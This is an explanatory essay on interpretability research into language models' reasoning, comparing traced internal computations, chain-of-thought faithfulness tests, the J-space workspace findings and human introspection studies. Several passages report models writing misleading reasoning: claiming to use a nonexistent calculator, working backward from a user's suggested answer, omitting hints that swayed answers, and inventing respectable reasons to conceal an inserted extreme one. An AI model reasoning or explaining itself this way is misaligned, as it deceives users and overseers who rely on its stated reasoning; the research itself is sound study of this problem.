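A model can predict what it will answer without knowing how it gets there. Asked what it would reply to 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku could add the numbers with its usual circuit and write 95. Its prediction would be correct even if it still described its method, wrongly, as carrying the 1. Naphade and colleagues use a separate term, "mechanistic introspection", for a model's knowledge of its own parameters, activity and circuits. Claude would need this kind of knowledge to explain its addition correctly, but they describe it as very limited even in large models and do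 not test it.

### Three traced chains of thought

Accuracy has a different meaning when the reasoning comes before the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful if the model can bypass them. The steps must therefore contribute to the answer, not just look plausible. In the paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced three pieces of written mathematics that look equally competent.

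In one example, a model is asked for the square root of 0.64. It writes that the square root of 64 is 8, and a graph of its computation shows that it does derive the 8 from the 64. When the researchers added different suggested final answers to the prompt, the model's output sometimes included second-guessing, but the model always found the 8 and reached the correct result.

In another example, the model needs the cosine of 23,423. It can't calculate this directly, so it writes that it is using a calculator, which it doesn't have, and gives a number. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. Their method could have missed some computation, and the guess may not be completely random. The cosine of a random angle is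 above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 per cent of the time, so a model that had learned this pattern could favour numbers near 1 and −1.

The last case uses the same cosine, but the user says they worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Because the model is going to multiply the cosine by 5 in the next step, it divides 4 by 5 and writes that the cosine is 0.8. The written steps then multiply 0.8 by 5 and appear to confirm the user's answer, even though the model calculated the cosine from that answer.

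Experiments show that the model did not get 0.8 by calculating the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. Someone who checked only the cosine step might have thought that the model had calculated the value and rounded it, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755.

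These are single examples, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. Because the method doesn't explain attention, it doesn't show why the model used the suggestion. But the comparison shows that the same model can follow its written steps on one problem and arrange them to fit an answer on another.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most tests of written reasoning examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers add a hint to a question, then check whether the answer changes to match it and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the history of this method. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers and other biasing features changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the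 answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

Young extended the test to 12 models with public parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own reply in an earlier conversation, and another to an answer key that someone had obtained without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

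The models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but acknowledged their own supposed earlier reply only 35.5 per cent of the time. Model size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, scored 81.0 and 56.3 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. The increase doesn't show that the model became more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. The rate also depends heavily on how responses are classified. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, a judge assessing whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave a rate of 53.9 per cent. A method that first searches for phrases such as "the professor believes" gave 97.3 per cent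 for the same responses, but it can count responses that mention the professor without acknowledging that the suggestion influenced the answer.

In a separate keyword count, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler possibility is that final replies leave out most of the reasoning because they are short and written to justify the answer. Either way, a user who reads only the final reply learns much less about the hint's influence.

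### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out without misdescribing the rest. A network combines many influences at once, and a few sentences can't list them all. If a hint makes a model consider option B more seriously, and the model then writes a real argument for B that determines its answer, the written reasoning is incomplete but is still part of what caused the answer.

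They tested this by replacing the reasoning with three dots, which should not change the answer if the reasoning plays no part in producing it. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of the cases classified as unfaithful by the hint test, and in 60 per cent for one small Llama model. They also used a statistical method that separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning, and found that hints could affect the answer through reasoning that never mentioned them.

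Another of their arguments is weaker, because repeated sampling can turn a low rate of mentioning the hint into a high one. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For the professor's suggestion, one Gemma model came close to 90 per cent with 16 samples, which they take as a sign that many of the omissions were due to limited space. But if each chain independently has a probability *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, which is about 90 per cent when *p* is only 13 per cent. In that case, 87 per cent of the individual chains still leave the hint out. Extra samples also made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking an answer.

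The objection weakens the usual conclusion from hint tests, because a model that doesn't mention a hint may still have used the steps it wrote. But it doesn't defend the model's explanation in the cosine example, where the step the model wrote was false.

### Changing the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein appeared in more than 99 per cent of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to avoid Einstein, and let it continue. Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of the lists after the insertion, depending on the model and the reason given.

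The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out, so the experiment tests both kinds of statement. Some of the inserted reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The models' answers disclosed these in 14 to 71 per cent of cases. Other reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and the answers disclosed these in only 1 to 18 per cent. They usually gave a made-up, more respectable reason instead, such as a wish to include a wider range of fields.

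Concealment explains this case better than it explains "carried the 1", because the real reason was written out in words. Qwen3 235B gave the real reason 70.9 per cent of the time when it was plausible but only 17.9 per cent when it was extreme, and a general inability to find the reason can't explain that difference. Hao and colleagues also found that patterns of activity associated with deception and flattery were strong during the invented explanations. However, post-training teaches the assistant never to express hatred of humans. The model may be writing what that character would say, and the character would have had a better reason for leaving Einstein out.

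Models sometimes reach an answer before they finish writing out their reasoning. For *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers trained classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. They also interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer at once. On easier questions, both methods found the final answer well before a reader could tell it from the text. The researchers called much of the remaining reasoning "performative". The gap was smaller on harder tasks. A model may therefore write out steps that it doesn't need for an easy problem but depend on similar steps for a harder one.

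### Carries in Olmo-3

Addition allows a closer comparison between written steps and internal activity, because every carry has a known value. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied three versions of Olmo-3 7B Instruct, a model whose developers have published each stage of its post-training. The first version had trained on sample replies, the second had also trained on comparisons between better and worse replies, and the final version had also gone through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Dalton asked each version to add two numbers of two, four or six digits, either giving only the answer or reasoning step by step first.

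Simple classifiers could read the carries from the model's internal activity about equally well in the first and final versions. But as with Texas and Austin, information can be present without the model using it, and it might not even come from a carrying step. In 36 + 59, the last digit of the total is 5, which is smaller than the 6 and the 9. This happens only when the column produces a carry, so a model that finds the last digit in some other way already has the information a classifier would need to work out the carry.

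To test whether the model uses the carry, Dalton tried to reverse it. In 247 + 135 = 382, for example, the units carry 1 into the tens. If an experiment changed only that carry to 0, the model should answer 372 instead. Dalton chose pairs of problems in which the change should likewise affect only one digit.

One method learned which part of the internal activity to swap between the two problems in a pair. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer for one pair with the first version and eight with the final one. Copying the activity directly, at a layer and position chosen in earlier trials, never produced the predicted answer. Pushing the activity in the direction that the classifiers used to recognise a carry also failed.

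These failures fit a model that has no separate carry to switch, but they don't establish that the carry is absent. It could be spread over many places or take a form that these methods can't isolate. Dalton also required the whole answer to be right. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the tens-digit neurons in Gemma 2 9B, the probability of the next digit shifted substantially in the predicted direction, but they used a different model, and shifting that probability is easier than producing a complete answer.

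Dalton then tested the role of the written carries by blocking later tokens from taking information from a chosen piece of text. With the original reasoning held fixed, hiding a statement that used a carry changed the predictions for later steps, more in the second and final versions than in the first. Hiding a heading or a repetition of the problem had little effect.

The result was less clear when the models wrote their own continuations. Hiding a single statement such as "The hundreds place is 2+4+1 (carry)" changed the relevant digit hardly more often than hiding a random piece of text. Dalton suspected that the model could recover the carry from the preceding step, which usually includes it, and so hid both steps together. In the final version, this changed the digit significantly more often than hiding a random pair of steps. It also affected other digits and sometimes kept the model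 from finishing, so the missing carry may not be the only cause. In the first version, the effect could not be distinguished from chance.

The final version's written reasoning was also the most useful. When Dalton gave each version's reasoning to the others, all three answered more accurately with the final version's text. They may have calculated from its steps or copied a result it already contained. On problems where the final version completed replies both with and without reasoning first, reasoning raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but this gain wasn't significantly larger than the first version's.

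The study covers one fairly small model, and the pattern it found was weaker for borrowing in subtraction. It supports the limited conclusion that the final version of Olmo-3 makes some use of the carries it writes down, even though nobody has found a carry inside the model that controls the answer in the same way.

### When the written method is the real one

Suppose a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to show its working before it answers 36 + 59. It writes that 6 + 9 is 15, carries the 1, and adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. If the forward pass that produces the 9 uses the 1 written in the text, the model really is carrying. It may still find 6 + 9 with a lookup feature and 3 + 5 + 1 with a group of rough rules, as it would for any other small sum. The model would then be following the school method in its written steps, but computing each step in an unfamiliar way.

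An experimenter could test this by changing the written carry to 2. A model that follows its text should add 3 + 5 + 2 to get 10 and answer 105. If it still answered 95, it would either have corrected the mistake or have computed the answer before writing the steps. Computing it beforehand is quite possible for such a small sum, since Claude can do it in a single pass. Longer sums are harder to finish in one pass because the number of layers is fixed, so the written steps are more likely to affect the answer.

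The statement "I carried the 1" is therefore false when it follows Claude's one-word answer, but it could be true if Claude had first carried the 1 in writing. That written procedure could be equivalent to a schoolchild's under Buller's standard, which requires matching intermediate states, if we count only the states on the page. It would not be equivalent under Dawson's standard, which also requires the same basic operations.

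## Internal processes that resemble human ones

When a model writes out an addition and carries the 1, it is following steps it could have copied from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in an unfamiliar way, but it also takes some recognisably human steps within a single forward pass, before it writes anything. Researchers have traced such steps as it answers medical and factual questions and composes rhyming verse.

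### From symptoms to a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a short medical case and asked which one other symptom to ask about. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly high. The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

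Although the prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, the attribution graph shows features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activating features for preeclampsia. Some of these respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia" in other texts. The preeclampsia features then activate features for other symptoms of the condition. The pregnancy contributes most to the diagnosis, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, are active at the same time.

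When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms also became inactive. The model's most likely question became one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. The model's choice of question therefore depends on an unstated diagnosis, which a rival diagnosis can replace. Medical students learn to reason in much the same way, by listing the likely conditions and asking what would confirm the leading one.

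Other cases were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. His symptoms activated features for heart failure, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also made this suggestion more likely, but they received only weak input from the symptoms. Asking about chest pain helps to distinguish the two conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared them in this way. In a case of sudden severe headache, features for meningitis were active although meningitis was unlikely.

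Lindsey and colleagues write that the model seems to use many heuristics in parallel, "some of which appear more clinically sound than others". So the preeclampsia graph fairly describes one important path to the answer, but other paths also contribute. The researchers also chose textbook cases, where the orderly path is probably easiest to find.

### Facts in two steps and rhymes in advance

To get from Dallas to Austin, the model first works out the unstated fact that Dallas is in Texas and then uses it, as it does with the unstated step in the diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the "Texas" features with features for places that are not US states. The answer still changed to the matching capital, but some of these replacements had to be stronger than those for other states. The second step may therefore be partly specialised for US states, rather than a general rule for finding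 capitals.

Rhyming verse requires a model to look ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

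These features also influenced the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different phrase that suited "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot couplet, making the same kind of change at any other token had no effect.

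Choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it is a familiar human technique. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning ahead.

### States that the model could put into words

People can report some of their thoughts, but not the processing that keeps them upright or turns sounds into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in Claude.

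Gurnee and colleagues took their predictions from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain how people become aware of information. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to these processes, so that we can report it, reason with it and use it for new purposes. The workspace has limited capacity, so information competes for entry. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of access is enough for subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, and comparing procedures doesn't require answering it.

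To find the states that Claude could report, they developed a method called the Jacobian lens. At each layer, the model's internal state at a token is a long list of numbers, *h*. A small change to *h* alters the state at the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. The researchers averaged it over token positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

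*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

They then multiply a particular state by *J* and pass the result through the model's usual last step, which scores tokens. This gives a ranked list of words that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging matters because a state could favour a word in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence.

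In about the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they show the next token. In the layers between, they often contain relevant words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned, the list includes "ERROR", according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the model's internal state. The J-space is the part of that state that can be reconstructed from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states, after allowing for what random directions would explain.

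### Does it work like a workspace?

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was at the top of the list. When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". This is only modest evidence, because they had defined the directions by their effect on the model's words.

A further experiment shows that these directions matter more for reports than the rest of the model's representation of the same concept. The researchers split Claude's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a part outside it. They then used each part for the swap, at equal strength. The part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the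 part outside it.

Claude can also bring a concept into the J-space on request. When it copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" appeared in the lists. Telling Claude not to think about a concept left that concept about as prominent as merely mentioning it. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

The J-space also contains intermediate steps in unspoken reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the spider first, and "spider" appears in the middle layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the "spider"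 direction doesn't just encode the answer 8.

If the J-space is a shared workspace, different processes should be able to use the same content. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider set of 192 trials, such swaps worked only 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with numbers.

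The closest parallel with people comes from tasks that use the same information in different ways. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when the researchers inserted a French sentence.

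Similarly, Claude tracks the number of characters in a line to decide where to break it, but the count doesn't appear in the J-space during that task. It does appear if someone asks how long the line is. A swap can then change Claude's answer from 46 to 65, but a similar swap doesn't affect where Claude breaks its lines. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to part of the visual system can guess where an object is while reporting that they can't see it.

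### What Claude can do without it

The researchers next removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that it could still say them. Claude still wrote fluently, and its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and grammar, picking the odd one out, and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the strongest version of the intervention. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher.

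Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. That fits the two-step questions well, but the other results allow a simpler explanation. Every task that Claude could still do required it to choose among given options, make a simple judgement or copy from a text, whereas the tasks it got worse at required it to produce the content itself. Claude got worse at trivia questions, although many of them need only one remembered fact, but not at exam questions that would make most people stop and think. The researchers acknowledge that what is automatic for Claude only partly matches what is automatic for people.

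Claude kept much more of its ability to solve mathematical word problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Written steps can apparently hold some of the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold, much as notes on paper do for a person.

A pretrained model also has a J-space, so the J-space doesn't belong only to the assistant character. Post-training does change what appears in it, however. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. While the post-trained model is still processing the user's message, its J-space contains "unsafe" and "dangerous". At the same point, the pretrained model's J-space contains words such as "pain" and "feels", which relate to the user. The J-space thus seems to be part of the predictor, and post-training fills more of it with the assistant's reactions.

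### How close is it to the brain's workspace?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the J-space resembles the brain's workspace in several ways. Claude can report the J-space's contents and use them for many purposes. Deliberate reasoning depends on the J-space, while routine processing does not. The J-space also has limited capacity and unusually wide connections to the rest of the network. Their commentary isn't entirely independent, because they exchanged drafts and suggestions with the Anthropic team, which ran new experiments in response.

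One of these experiments concerned ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing way in which information seems to enter awareness. The researchers gave Claude an input that blended two countries, such as a mixture of the internal codes for their names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but the internal state settled on one country from a little over a third of the way through the network. Dehaene and Naccache had also asked about capacity, because 25 active directions seemed like a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in mind. Many of those directions were related words for one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

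They also proposed a test in which the model must hold back an obvious response. Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space made Claude about five times as likely to name France by mistake, but had little effect when the task was to name the country the sentence did describe. In people, the prefrontal cortex similarly helps suppress habitual responses.

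Many differences remain. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to rely on specialised neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network's processing. Signals in the brain can circulate and sustain a thought indefinitely, but those in a forward pass go through each layer once. However, the model's attention layers give it ready access to everything earlier in the text, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. Claude also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memories in its parameters. Gurnee and colleagues add that human thoughts can be images or planned movements, while the J-space consists almost entirely of words. That may be because the lens can find only concepts with one-token names, or because the model can only produce words.

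The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and objects to starting from what a model can verbalise. That starting point does risk circularity, since states selected for their effect on words are bound to influence reports. But circularity doesn't explain why the same states also affect the number of legs given in an answer and don't affect line breaks. The objection therefore counts more against conclusions about consciousness than against the evidence of two kinds of processing.

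Hoel's technical objections bear more directly on that evidence. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he found no clear division into early, workspace and output layers when he examined open-weight models with Anthropic's own code. He also points out that much of the same structure appears with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's last step to an earlier layer without the correction by *J*. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the logit lens works well in later layers, and concede that they drew the boundary between workspace and output layers partly after seeing the results.

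Outside evidence is still limited. Anthropic says that Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the website Hugging Face, reports a smaller check that applied both lenses to Google's Gemma 3 4B. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The check didn't change the model's internal state, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses the concept. *J-Space* also considers the evidence too weak to say that evolution and training produced the same workspace. A shared format for intermediate results may simply be useful to any system that reuses them.

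### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Other researchers compare models with brains directly. They record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, using either a scanner that tracks blood flow or electrodes in patients being treated for epilepsy. They then run the same text through a language model and take its internal state at each word. They fit a weighted sum of the numbers in that state to the activity at each place in the brain, using part of the recording, and then use the weights to predict the rest. The model's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured activity.

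In *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict human brain activity. The best models predicted nearly all the variation that was not noise in some sets of recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity.

Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2025, *Nature Communications*) also studied the order of processing. They recorded from electrodes in nine patients listening to a half-hour podcast and compared the recordings with the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. In important language areas, the model's later layers best matched activity that came later after each word. This is better evidence of a similar process than a single overall score, because it compares a sequence of states. But any system that starts with individual words and gradually adds context might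 produce the same order.

The main objection is that a model can contain the right information without using it as the brain does. If a brain area responds more strongly to concrete nouns, any system that distinguishes them from other words will help to predict that area's activity, even a table of words and their properties. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth make a broader version of this argument in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024). They found that skill at predicting the next word was neither the only nor the best explanation of which internal states matched the brain. They suggest that models predict brain activity well because they capture many different properties of language.

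Some of the scores may also have simpler causes. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined three widely used sets of brain recordings. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, so randomly splitting a recording into fitting and testing parts can inflate the scores. On one set, they explained most of a trained model's score with sentence length, word position and fixed descriptions of word meanings that largely ignore context.

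Comparisons with brain recordings show that models and brains represent some of the same information about language, and that a simple formula can relate the two representations. To show that both use this information in the same way, researchers would need to change it in the model and in the brain and compare the effects. They can replace "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude, but Dehaene and Naccache say that neuroscientists hope to run such an experiment but cannot yet.

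### One calculation at two levels of detail

Gurnee and colleagues also found human-like and unfamiliar processing together in arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 without writing any steps. In the J-space, 21 reached the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 at about 79 per cent, and 49 in the last few layers. When the researchers changed the internal state to represent a different intermediate number, the answer changed accordingly, but only if they made the change near the layer where the intermediate number normally appeared.

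Sonnet 4.5 goes through the same three numbers. Swapping 21 for 63 in its J-space made 133 (63 * 2 + 7) much more likely, and swapping 42 for 63 made 70 (63 + 7) more likely. Sonnet also seems to treat "* 2" as doubling, as a person might. "Doubled" appears in its J-space, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 * 3 + 7). If we compare only the main intermediate results, these models match a person who works out the bracket, doubles it and adds 7. They don't combine all the terms at once, which is what Kisako and colleagues suspected smaller models do.

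The resemblance does not extend to how Sonnet gets the 21. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number in the J-space had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside it. The number swaps that failed in all 48 trials suggest the same, although the lens may be poor at finding how the model represents small numbers.

The researchers also applied the lens to some of the addition features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature for sums ending in 95 takes its input from numbers that end in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are near 95, which agrees with the earlier account of how the model adds. A model could therefore go through the same intermediate results as a person, from 21 to 42 to 49, but do each addition in a way that nobody teaches.

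How closely the model's processing resembles a human's depends on the task as well as the level of detail. Named intermediate steps appear when the model has to work something out and then use it for another purpose, such as a diagnosis that suggests a question or a rhyme that shapes a line. They are much less evident in routine tasks such as deciding where to break a line or adding two small numbers. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which kind of processing a new task will involve.

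The methods used in these studies are also more likely to detect the human-like parts of a model's computation. The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that have a name, and researchers label the features in attribution graphs with concepts they recognise. Even in the graph for (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the internal state that the lens could not match to a named concept.

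## How people calculate and how well they can report it

Adults who add in their heads often don't use the method taught in school, and Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't use it to add 36 and 59 either. Psychologists have studied mental arithmetic for decades, mostly by timing people and asking how they got each answer.

### Remembering, counting and regrouping

LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) questioned the common assumption that adults always remember the answers to one-digit sums. They asked adults how they had solved each problem, and the adults reported remembering the answer 71 per cent of the time, a figure cited in *Give or Take*, a later study of addition and subtraction. On other problems, people counted or changed the sum into an easier one, for example by treating 6 + 7 as 6 + 6 + 1. Participants in *Give or Take* similarly reported that, for addition, they remembered the answer 63 per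 cent of the time, counted 24 per cent of the time and changed the problem into an easier one 10 per cent of the time.

This mixture helps explain why adults take longer over 9 + 6 than over 3 + 2. LeFevre and colleagues attributed the delay mainly to people switching to slower procedures when the total is above 10. Psychologists still dispute this, because people also slow down as totals rise towards 10, and on problems whose answers they say they remembered. They may be counting too fast to notice, in which case they would be misreporting how they do even very simple sums.

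Larger numbers allow more methods. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges sorted children's descriptions of how they had subtracted, and agreed on 97 per cent of the problems. Some children subtracted the units and then the tens, as the school method requires. Others broke the problem into smaller ones and worked from left to right, or counted down one at a time. An adult can likewise work out 36 + 59 without carrying, by adding 60 to get 96 and then taking away 1.

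Each of these procedures relies on memory. To solve 9 + 4 by counting on from 9, a person has to update the total through 10, 11, 12 and 13 while keeping track of how many steps they have taken. Experiments in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* found that all the main strategies use the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention and updates information, and that counting uses it most. *Working memory and children's mental addition* (Adams and Hitch, 1997) found that children aged 7 to 11 could add larger numbers if the numbers stayed in view. Their knowledge of arithmetic was the same either way, so memory must have been limiting them.

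These limits favour procedures that work one step at a time and keep only a few things in mind, whereas a model's fixed number of layers favours short, parallel procedures. Even if a model and a person learned arithmetic from the same textbook, we could expect them to develop different ways of adding quickly.

### Exact and approximate arithmetic in the brain

People seem to have separate routes for exact and approximate arithmetic. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999), Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues trained Russian–English bilinguals, in one of their languages, to choose the exact total for some sums and the nearest estimate for others. Participants were slower at the exact sums when tested in the other language, but not at the estimates. They were also slower on new exact sums than on practised ones, but could estimate new totals about as quickly as familiar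 ones.

Dehaene and colleagues concluded that people store exact sums in a form tied to language, but estimate using a sense of quantity that doesn't depend on language. Brain scans supported this, since estimating produced more activity in both parietal lobes, and exact addition produced more in a left frontal region associated with language. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen had earlier described a patient with brain damage who accepted slightly wrong answers to 2 + 2 but rejected 9.

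Claude adds 36 and 59 using two paths, one for the rough size and one for the exact last digit, which at first look similar to people's routes for estimation and exact arithmetic. Researchers can also disrupt one of Claude's paths and leave the other mostly intact, much as the patient lost exact arithmetic but could still estimate. The main difference is that Claude uses both paths to produce one exact total, and neither would be enough by itself. In the bilingual study, each route could do its own task, because the researchers asked for either an exact total or an estimate. Claude's exact path also supplies only the last digit, 5, while a person's exact route supplies a whole total, such as 15 for 6 + 9.

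Human estimates may also be too coarse for Claude's method, which needs an estimate within 5 of the total. If the total is 95, someone whose estimates are typically off by 10 per cent would miss by 9 or 10, and so would often choose 85 or 105. People can use an estimate to notice that 905 must be wrong, but they are then checking an answer they already have. I know of no study in which people find the last digit and the rough size separately and then combine them.

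### Plausible reasons for behaviour

Much of this evidence depends on people's own reports, and research suggests that such reports can be badly wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) described experiments that influenced people's behaviour and then asked them to explain it. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean–moon", and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, including "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Since some students gave the expected answers without memorising the pairs, some of those reasons may have been correct, but others must have left out the pairs'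 influence.

In an older experiment on problem solving, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which other tests had shown to be no help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

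Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain what influenced them by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they mostly share with others. If so, someone who wasn't there should be able to give much the same answer. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a fictional job application, varying details such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. For ratings of intelligence, participants' reports of what had influenced them correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects. Observers who had only heard a summary of the details did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and observers were about as inaccurate. However, a later reanalysis of this study found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

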